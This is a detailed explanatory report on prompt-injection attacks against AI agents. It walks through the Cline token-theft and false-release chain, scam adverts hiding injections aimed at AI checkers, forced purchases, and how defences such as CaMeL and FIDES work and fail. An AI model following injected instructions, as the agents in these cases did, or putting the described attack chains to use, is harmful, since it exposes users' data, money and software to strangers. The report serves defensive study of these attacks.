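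The researchers estimate that combining other measures, including confirmations and stricter separation between agents, would reduce the window attack from critical to medium risk. They based this estimate on their judgment of how much skill and equipment an attacker would then need, not on attacks against a protected system.

### Cline: a false release of a coding tool

Cline is an open-source coding agent with millions of installations. On 21 December 2025 its developers set up Claude to sort the bug reports that people submitted on GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could submit one, and Claude could run commands on the machine that processed it. Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, showed how this could let a stranger publish a false version of Cline:

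1. The attacker puts instructions in the title of a bug report. Claude follows them and installs a package, which runs the attacker's code.
2. The code fills GitHub's cache, a store of files that automated jobs reuse, with more than 10 gigabytes of junk. GitHub then deletes the older entries, and the code puts altered files in their place.
3. Every night, another job builds a test version of Cline. It loads the altered files, which run with access to the tokens for publishing Cline.
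4. The attacker takes the tokens and publishes a release.

The bug-sorting job shared a cache with the job that held the tokens. The developers may have thought the bug-sorting job was safe because it had few permissions of its own. The tokens for test versions could also publish the main version, because the VS Code and OpenVSX marketplaces tie a token to a publisher rather than to a single product. When Khan tried the first step on a copy of the project, Claude Opus 4.5 ran the attacker's code every time.

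Khan reported the problem on 1 January 2026 and tried three more times to reach the company before publishing it on 9 February. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) states that the developers removed the vulnerable jobs within 30 minutes and began replacing the tokens. They deleted the wrong token for npm, a service that distributes software packages. They checked npm's overview page, which showed no active tokens, but the exposed one didn't appear there.

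On 17 February someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The only change from the previous version was that it also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent. The release stayed up for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads. The number of machines may be lower, since automated systems download packages too.

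The attacker did not need to wait for Khan's article, because Khan's tests were already visible in a public repository. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, traced the theft to a bug report from 28 January that copied those tests. Bargury believes the attacker was a bug hunter giving a demonstration, because the same account had tested a repository that another company had set up for bug hunters. The Hacker News (2026) quotes a researcher at the security company Endor Labs who considered the impact low, partly because the release installed OpenClaw without starting its background service.

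Egress control would have helped only partly here. According to Bargury, the attacker's code sent the tokens to an outside address, and an allowlist on the nightly job could have blocked that request. But the job needed to contact GitHub and the software marketplaces, so the attacker could have tried to post the tokens on GitHub instead. The code could also have published a false release from inside the job, without taking the tokens anywhere.

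Khan recommended limiting the bug-sorting agent to reading files and making the few GitHub calls it needed, keeping shared caches out of release jobs, and using separate publishing accounts for test versions. Any one of these would have broken the chain described above, each at a different point, and none depends on recognising a hostile title.

Another possible defence is trusted publishing, in which npm accepts a release from a named build job that presents a short-lived credential. Sources disagree on when Cline adopted it. GitLab reproduces an advisory stating that Cline's npm publishing "now" uses such credentials, while StepSecurity, a security company, found that all the earlier legitimate releases had already used trusted publishing. If StepSecurity is right, the developers had a safer way to publish but left the old one enabled. The researcher at Endor Labs advised developers to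 disable publishing with traditional tokens as well as adopting trusted publishing. Cline's developers also required a maintainer's approval for production releases, but the stolen token bypassed that too. Trusted publishing alone wouldn't stop code already running inside the trusted job.

### False approvals and forced purchases

An attack can succeed without the model using any tool. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a scam page advertising military glasses that contained 24 hidden attempts to make an AI advert checker approve it. The scammer used invisible text, several languages and various encodings, presumably hoping that one attempt would get through. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack fooled a working advert checker.

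The final step would have been a false approval. The operator can't block the channel that carries it, because the model's legitimate answers use the same channel. The operator could block the last step by allowing the model only to reject adverts or pass them to a person. That would work, but someone would then have to look at every acceptable advert, which is the work the operator bought the model to avoid.

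An earlier control may therefore be better here. If the checker was given only what a visitor sees, it would not read most of the hidden text, but it would still read visible instructions, like those Unit 42 found at the bottom of a fake betting site.

People who would not think of themselves as attackers also try to make assistants give false answers. Microsoft caught companies from 14 industries trying to plant recommendations in assistants' memories, and free tools made the planting easier. A user who gets a biased recommendation has lost no data and may never notice.

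When an attack causes a payment, the harm can be measured. Unit 42 found a web script that tried to make agents sign their users up for a paid plan. An allowlist would not protect an agent that has to buy from unfamiliar shops. In November 2024 someone persuaded an AI agent called Freysa to transfer $47,000 in cryptocurrency, which Schneier and colleagues count as the first real financial impact of such an attack. Freysa was a public contest that invited people to try this, so it shows that an agent can be persuaded to transfer money, but not that criminals were doing it.

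### Limiting what an agent can do

The table shows how an allowlist and four other controls would have affected the final step in each case.

| Control | Amazon Q | Gemini window | Cline release | Scam advert | Forced purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowlist of destinations | No effect | No effect | Could block the token theft, but not a release from inside the job | No effect | No effect if the shop is permitted |
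| Reversible actions | Restores files if the copies survive | Closes the window, perhaps too late | Stops new installations only | Removes the advert, but doesn't repay its victims | May allow a refund |
| Spending cap | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | Limits the loss |
| Narrow credentials | Stops it if the agent can't delete | Stops it if the agent can't control windows | Stops it if test jobs can't publish the main version | No effect | Stops it if the agent can't pay |
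| Approval | Stops it if the user refuses | Stops it if the user refuses | Stops it if no token can bypass it | Stops it if the reviewer notices the scam | Stops it if the user refuses |

Making actions reversible restricts users the least, because the agent can still do everything it did before. Dana's assistant could move messages to a bin that keeps them for 30 days. But the agent must not be able to empty the bin. Ransomware gangs often destroy a victim's backups before encrypting anything, and a hijacked agent with enough permissions could do the same. Someone also has to notice the damage within the 30 days.

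A spending cap has to limit the total. The purchase rule that Díaz and colleagues gave as an example lets payments under $100 through, so an attacker could make 50 payments of $99, spending $4,950 without a single question. If the agent can spend at most *C* a day, and the user takes *d* days to notice, the loss is at most

*C* × *d*

If Dana's firm set a cap of $200 a day and checked the account weekly, it could lose no more than $1,400. That limit holds only if ordinary code or the bank enforces the cap and the agent can't raise it.

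Narrow credentials are the strongest of these controls when the agent doesn't need the dangerous action. An assistant that summarises mail, for example, doesn't need permission to delete it. Narrow credentials help much less when the dangerous action is the agent's job. A coding agent has to change code, and no permission setting can allow good changes while blocking bad ones.

Human approval makes the most sense for irreversible actions that an agent needs only rarely, such as publishing a release or deleting a database. People are poor at checking a long series of approval requests, so the other controls also help by keeping the number of requests small.

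None of this does much to prevent harm from false answers. A wrong summary of a contract involves no deletion, payment or permission, and the harm happens when somebody believes it.

### How well published attacks reflect real ones

A defender could still argue for stopping theft first. Schneier and colleagues found that exfiltration was the most common final action in published attacks, and their table lists theft or leakage of data in 20 of the 36 cases. In another five, the attacker got the agent to run code, which can lead to theft, ransomware or other damage. On these figures, perfect egress control would have stopped the main harm in more than half of the cases.

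However, the table reflects what researchers choose to demonstrate. They can steal data from their own test accounts without damaging anything, and a secret arriving on their server clearly proves to a vendor that the attack works. They have less reason to demonstrate wiping a cloud account. The table also omits the Amazon Q incident, which falls within the period covered.

In April 2026, Google published a study of what real attackers were doing. It searched Common Crawl, an archive that captures two to three billion web pages a month, for well-known injection phrases. A Gemini model then judged the context, and people checked the results. Most of the injections were pranks, advice to AI summarisers, or attempts to promote a business or keep AI agents away. A few tried to steal data, but Google found no significant use of the exfiltration prompts that researchers had published in 2025. Some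 sites tried to make agents delete all the files on a user's machine, but Google thought these attempts were unlikely to work.

Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no counts, so the rise could be from a very small base. The archive leaves out most social media. It also contains no private email, which ShadowLeak and EchoLeak used to reach their targets. The search would also tend to miss an injection that reads like an ordinary office message. The search is therefore better evidence that crude attacks are common than that sophisticated theft is rare.

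Unit 42 found attacks with a wider range of goals on live web pages. Its examples include four attempted transactions, one attempt to extract sensitive information, and attempts to delete databases and crash servers. These examples are not a representative sample, and Unit 42's parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells protection against such attacks.

Published research is a good guide to what attackers could do, but not to how often they try each attack. A defender can learn more from the agent's own permissions. For an assistant that can read a mailbox but not change it, theft is probably the worst likely outcome, so blocking the ways data can leave deserves most of the effort. For a coding agent with keys to a company's cloud, deletion could do more damage than a leak, and an allowlist won't prevent it because the list has to include the cloud provider.

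## Checking every consequential action against where its data came from

A late defence broader than an allowlist checks every consequential action, including sending data, deleting a file or opening a window, and allows or refuses it based on where the data behind it came from. Dana's assistant could then delete the month's invoices at Dana's request, but not because of a line in a stranger's price list.

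### Labels and how they spread

Computer scientists call this method information-flow control and have worked on it since the 1970s. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, an article about adding it to agents, describes three steps:

1. **Label the data.** Everything the agent takes in gets an integrity label, such as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which can be a list of the people who may read it.
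2. **Pass the labels on.** Whatever the agent computes from the data inherits the strictest combination of its labels.
3. **Check each action.** Before a tool runs, ordinary code compares the labels with the tool's policy, and allows the call, blocks it or asks a person.

A result that draws on both trusted and untrusted data counts as untrusted. A result that draws on two documents may go only to people who could read both. In Microsoft's example, Alex asks an agent to answer some emails. One is from Priya and previews the quarterly sales figures. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but has no permission to see them yet. Once the agent has read both, the people who may read its reply are

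{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

so the agent can't send the reply to Marco without asking Alex. Nobody attacked the agent in this example, so a classifier for hostile text would have had nothing to find.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes two basic policies. One permits a consequential action only if no untrusted data influenced it. The other permits the agent to send data only if every recipient is allowed to read it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) allows a tool call that sends data if it satisfies either policy. A user can then deliberately share a private file, but an agent acting on untrusted text can send data only to people who already had access to it.

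The check is deterministic once the labels are right. A stranger can't change an email's label by rewording it, because the label depends on who sent it. The policy on consequential actions also covers harm that doesn't involve sending anything out. For example, it would have stopped the title of a stranger's calendar invitation from causing an agent to open the windows in Nassi and colleagues' attack, because the title is untrusted.

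The drawback is that once an ordinary agent reads a single email, everything it does afterwards has to count as untrusted. All the text goes into one prompt, and nobody can reliably tell which parts influenced the model's next decision. Dana's assistant could therefore do almost nothing in response to her mail.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, avoids this problem by keeping untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. It builds on the dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its parts:

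- The **planning model** sees the user's request but nothing that the tools return. It writes the whole plan in advance, as a program in a restricted form of Python.
- The **isolated model** reads untrusted text and extracts the facts the plan needs, such as a name. It has no tools.
- The **interpreter** runs the program and makes the tool calls. It stores each result as a variable, with a record of where the value came from and who may read it.
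- The **policies** are functions that the interpreter runs before a tool call. Each one receives the tool's name, its arguments and their labels, and returns a decision to allow or deny the call.

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, goes through the CaMeL paper's main example. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and mentions that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The plan has five steps:

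1. Find the notes of the latest meeting.
2. Have the isolated model extract the document's name.
3. Have the isolated model extract Bob's email address.
4. Fetch the document with that name.
5. Send it to that address.

Suppose an attacker has added instructions to the notes. The attacker can't add a step to the plan, such as deleting a folder, because the planning model never reads the notes. But the instructions can make the isolated model return the attacker's address in step 3, and with only the dual LLM pattern, the agent would then send the document there. In CaMeL, the address has a label showing that it came from the notes. The policy for sending email requires a trusted recipient, so the interpreter stops before step 5 and can ask the user to approve the address.

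The policy does not detect that the address is false. Bob's real address would come from the same notes and lead to the same question, unless the user's settings already listed it as trusted. The attacker could also change the document's name so that Bob received the wrong file. A policy on who may read that file would catch this only if Bob wasn't allowed to read it.

Dana's request for a summary would produce a shorter plan: fetch the morning's mail, have the isolated model summarise it, and show her the result. The hidden lines could not start a search for bank details, because the plan contains no search. They might still make the isolated model add an image to the summary whose address contains text from the morning's other messages. Costa and colleagues treat answers to the user as harmless by default, but EchoLeak and SearchLeak both sent data out through an answer. Microsoft's later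 article suggests treating links to unapproved sites as a public channel, so they would go through the same check as an email.

### FIDES: letting the planner look

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, plans one step at a time. When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool or have an isolated model answer a question about it. If it reads the contents itself, the whole conversation becomes untrusted, which limits what the agent can do next.

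This makes FIDES more flexible than CaMeL. If a user asks an agent to complete today's tasks from a to-do list, the agent can't select its tools until it has read the list. A CaMeL plan can branch between steps the planner has already written, but it can't gain new ones.

FIDES can also restrict the isolated model's answer to a yes or no. That gives an attacker one bit of influence, which is too little to carry an injected instruction, so a policy may let the agent act on the answer. An attacker who changed the answer could still do harm if the question were whether to pay an invoice.

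The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo, which has 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack settings. They compared it with an ordinary agent and with one whose planner never sees untrusted data. All the agents in the table used GPT-4o. The attack counts leave out cases that AgentDojo scored as successful attacks but the researchers judged were not.

| Agent | Policy checks | Successful attacks | Office tasks completed | Travel | Banking | Slack |
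|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | Off | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary | On | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Planner never sees untrusted data | Off | 0 | 47.5% | 43.0% | 57.4% | 38.1% |
| FIDES | Off | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES | On | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

An ordinary agent with policy checks is defended only at the last step. The model reads the injection and may follow it, but the check blocks the resulting action. Hiding untrusted data from the planner works earlier, because the planner never receives the injected instructions. CaMeL and FIDES combine the two measures, so they defend an earlier step as well as the last. In this test, each measure stopped every attack by itself, so combining them added no security. But FIDES with checks completed more tasks than the ordinary agent with checks in every area except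 travel.

AgentDojo's attacks are fixed, which made them a poor test of classifiers, but that matters less here because rewording an attack doesn't change its label. An adaptive attacker would instead look for a missing label or a badly written policy.

### What the restrictions cost

CaMeL's developers wrote, in a passage Willison quotes, that it "effectively solves the AgentDojo benchmark". Three other groups have since rerun CaMeL and confirmed its security, but they found that it completed far fewer tasks than the undefended agent in the table.

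When *SecureClaw* (2026) reran the tests, none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. *AgentSys* (2026) also reports no successful attacks, with 29.97% of ordinary tasks completed. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) tested only the banking tasks. CaMeL blocked every attack with its policies on and completed 18 of 48 runs, about half as many as with them off. A few attacks succeeded when the policies were off.

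All three groups were presenting their own systems, and *SecureClaw* had to adapt CaMeL's released code to its tests, so CaMeL might do better if its developers ran it. According to Kolluri and colleagues, the developers of CaMeL and FIDES reported losses of up to 30% for their own systems. CaMeL also uses more computing. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that the median AgentDojo task took 2.82 times as much input text and 2.73 times as much output with CaMeL as with no defence.

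Better models should recover some of the loss. When Costa and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with the reasoning model o1, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks, up from 41%. But a better model can't complete a task that the policy forbids. About 44% of the banking tasks require the agent to read something before it can decide what to do, and many involve following instructions in a file. Garby and colleagues quote another team's observation that many AgentDojo tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit".

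The drawbacks are greater for agents that operate a computer through its screen, because a planner without access to the screen must include steps for everything that might appear there. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) found that such plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five and four in AgentDojo. Their version of CaMeL kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

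Kolluri and colleagues argue that completion rates are an unfair measure, because real agents without these defences ask a person before acting. So they counted the approvals each agent needed for the tasks it completed. With the model o3-mini, an ordinary agent needed 48.2 approvals on average for the whole set, while FIDES needed 18.8. The ordinary agent completed 24.3% of tasks without any approval, FIDES completed 50.1%, and their own agent, Prudentia, completed 59.1%. Needing fewer approvals improves security, since people pay less attention as the number of prompts grows.

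Prudentia takes the policies into account when it plans. It can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of untrusted data. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions. This saves effort but makes that one decision riskier, because approving Dana's price list would also make its hidden lines trusted. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of these prompts to future work.

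### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

A developer can apply a similar idea to a whole session without labelling any data. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that, until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** It processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
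- **C:** It can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should have supervision, such as human approval. The rule extends the lethal trifecta by including sensitive systems in B and changing something in C, so it covers an agent that deletes files as well as one that leaks them.

Meta applies the rule to an email assistant in three ways. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, which removes A, or work without real data, which removes B. The third option, and the only last-step defence, limits C by letting the assistant send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

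The rule is coarser than information-flow control. Once a session has handled a web page and a private file, the agent can't send any message unsupervised, even one that uses nothing from either. But an agent can change configuration during a session. Meta describes an agent that browses the web without access to private data, then permanently disables its outside communication before it opens internal systems.

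The protection depends on what counts as removing a property. For a travel assistant, Meta suggests allowing web requests only to addresses from trusted sources, not to ones the agent has constructed. The ZombieAgent attack and Paul's fake coffee shop attack both got past rules against constructed addresses by supplying complete addresses for the agent to use. Meta's rule would stop these attacks only if none of the trusted sources passed on links from strangers.

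### Early deployments

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced on 20 May that FIDES is available to developers as an experimental part of Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Its example is an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub. A hostile report contains instructions to read a file of secrets and post the contents as a public comment. The agent may read the file, but the conversation then becomes private, and the comment tool accepts only public data. The framework therefore blocks the comment or asks a person to approve it.

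In that example, the main model reads the hostile report and may be fooled by it, so only the last step provides protection. By default, though, the framework hides untrusted text from the main model, as CaMeL does. A developer can switch between the two designs with one setting.

GitHub's connector can now attach labels too. According to Microsoft, it marks material from public repositories as public and untrusted, and material from private ones as private and trusted. An agent that has read both then can't post publicly without review, which would have stopped the leak that Invariant Labs demonstrated. Trusting everything in a private repository is a simplification, because the repository may contain a customer's message or a file copied from elsewhere. GitHub's command-line agent, Copilot CLI, can enforce policies based on these labels, but the feature is experimental and covers only some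 of the connector's tools.

### Writing the policies

Somebody has to label each source of data and write a policy for each tool. CaMeL's developers acknowledge this burden, and Willison is nervous about any system that requires ordinary users to think about security policies.

Small omissions can leave a tool unprotected. *The Same Zero* (2026) describes a gate that checked who would receive an agent's messages and payments. The check was deterministic and looked for fields with names such as "recipient" and "to", so it would have missed the "recipients", "cc" and "bcc" fields in AgentDojo's email tool every time.

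If a developer forgets to label a tool, Agent Framework treats the tool's data as trusted and public by default, which leaves the agent less protected without showing an error. Microsoft is considering the opposite default, which would block more legitimate work but make missing labels obvious.

CaMeL's policies also apply to only one tool call at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team whose agent must resolve or escalate every incident ticket before it finishes. No check on a single call can enforce this rule. Their extension, CaMeLoT, converts the plan into a diagram of possible states and checks every path through it before any tool runs. If a path breaks a rule, the planner receives that path as feedback and tries to repair the plan. The method can reject safe plans because it simplifies loops.

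### Leaks through choices

An agent can reveal a secret through its choice of actions as well as through the data it sends. If it emails a customer only when the account balance is high, sending the email reveals something about the balance, regardless of the text. Costa and colleagues chose not to track this kind of leak in FIDES because doing so would block most public actions after the agent had read anything private.

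CaMeL tries to track how secret data affects which instructions run, but Garby and colleagues found a gap. Suppose a program starts by marking a customer as rich and removes the mark only if the balance is low. If the balance is high, the instruction to remove the mark never runs, so CaMeL never labels the mark as secret. An email that depends on the mark can then go out and reveal that the balance is high. An attacker who can't write the plan would need the planner to produce a program like this, so the gap is more a flaw in CaMeL's guarantee than a ready-made attack.

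They found another gap in the code around the interpreter, which retries failed attempts. A secret can affect whether a policy blocks an attempt, but the retry loop does not track this dependence. Each retry could leak one bit, so enough retries could reveal the whole secret.

Garby and colleagues address this with a small programming language for agents and a computer-checked proof that labels follow the data throughout a program, including through choices of this kind. An agent they built in the language completed roughly twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policies enabled. The proof assumes that developers label the sources correctly and put checks on the sensitive tools.

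### Agents that call other agents

Labels can also disappear when one agent hands work to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected with CaMeL but without additional policies. They planted an instruction in the database. A coordinator then asked a database agent for information on job applicants, had it summarised, and asked a notification agent to send the summary to a colleague.

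Neither the coordinator's planner nor the database agent's planner read the instruction. But the coordinator included the summary in its request to the notification agent, which treats the coordinator as its user. The notification agent's planner therefore read the planted text as part of a trusted request and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. The calendar attack on Gemini crossed from one agent to another in much the same way.

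The researchers' fix sends trusted instructions and untrusted data through separate channels, so that both keep their labels when passed between agents. On a version of AgentDojo with several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately, and 0.0% with the fix. The fix made the agents less useful, but only modestly for the strongest models.

### Deception that breaks no rule

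These systems trust the user's request completely. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists this trust as one of CaMeL's main gaps. In Anthropic's internal exercise, an employee pasted a researcher's instructions into Claude Code, and CaMeL's planner would have treated them as the employee's own. It would also have trusted the destructive prompt in Amazon Q, because that prompt arrived as part of the assistant's software.

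Attackers can also exploit choices already in the plan, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. A plan for browsing the web usually includes a step for closing cookie notices, so the researchers put a fake notice inside an advert. The isolated model reported where to click, and the agent followed its own plan to the attacker's site. Writing a policy against this is hard because a click at a given point on the screen might close a notice or open a malicious page. The researchers tried comparing the screenshot with the page's code and asking a second model, but both checks are probabilistic, and the researchers found attacks that could get past them.

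An attacker who only wants to mislead the user does not need to make any action go wrong. Costa and colleagues point out that an email could instruct the isolated model to produce an empty summary. The plan would run correctly, and every policy would allow it. A stricter policy could block text derived from untrusted sources, but then Dana's assistant could not summarise her mail.

The hardest case is when a user wants the agent to follow instructions in a document. Garby and colleagues asked CaMeL to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. With no policies in force, the planner wrote a loop with a branch for every tool, so whoever wrote the file could choose what the agent did without altering the plan.

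Their own agent failed on a similar task, in which the user asked it to pay a bill described in a file and the attacker had replaced the file. Both of the attacks that succeeded, out of 1,296 attempts, were on this task. The agent had treated the file as trusted to do what the user asked. When the researchers removed its ability to treat data as trusted, the attack failed, but the agent could no longer pay genuine bills from a file.
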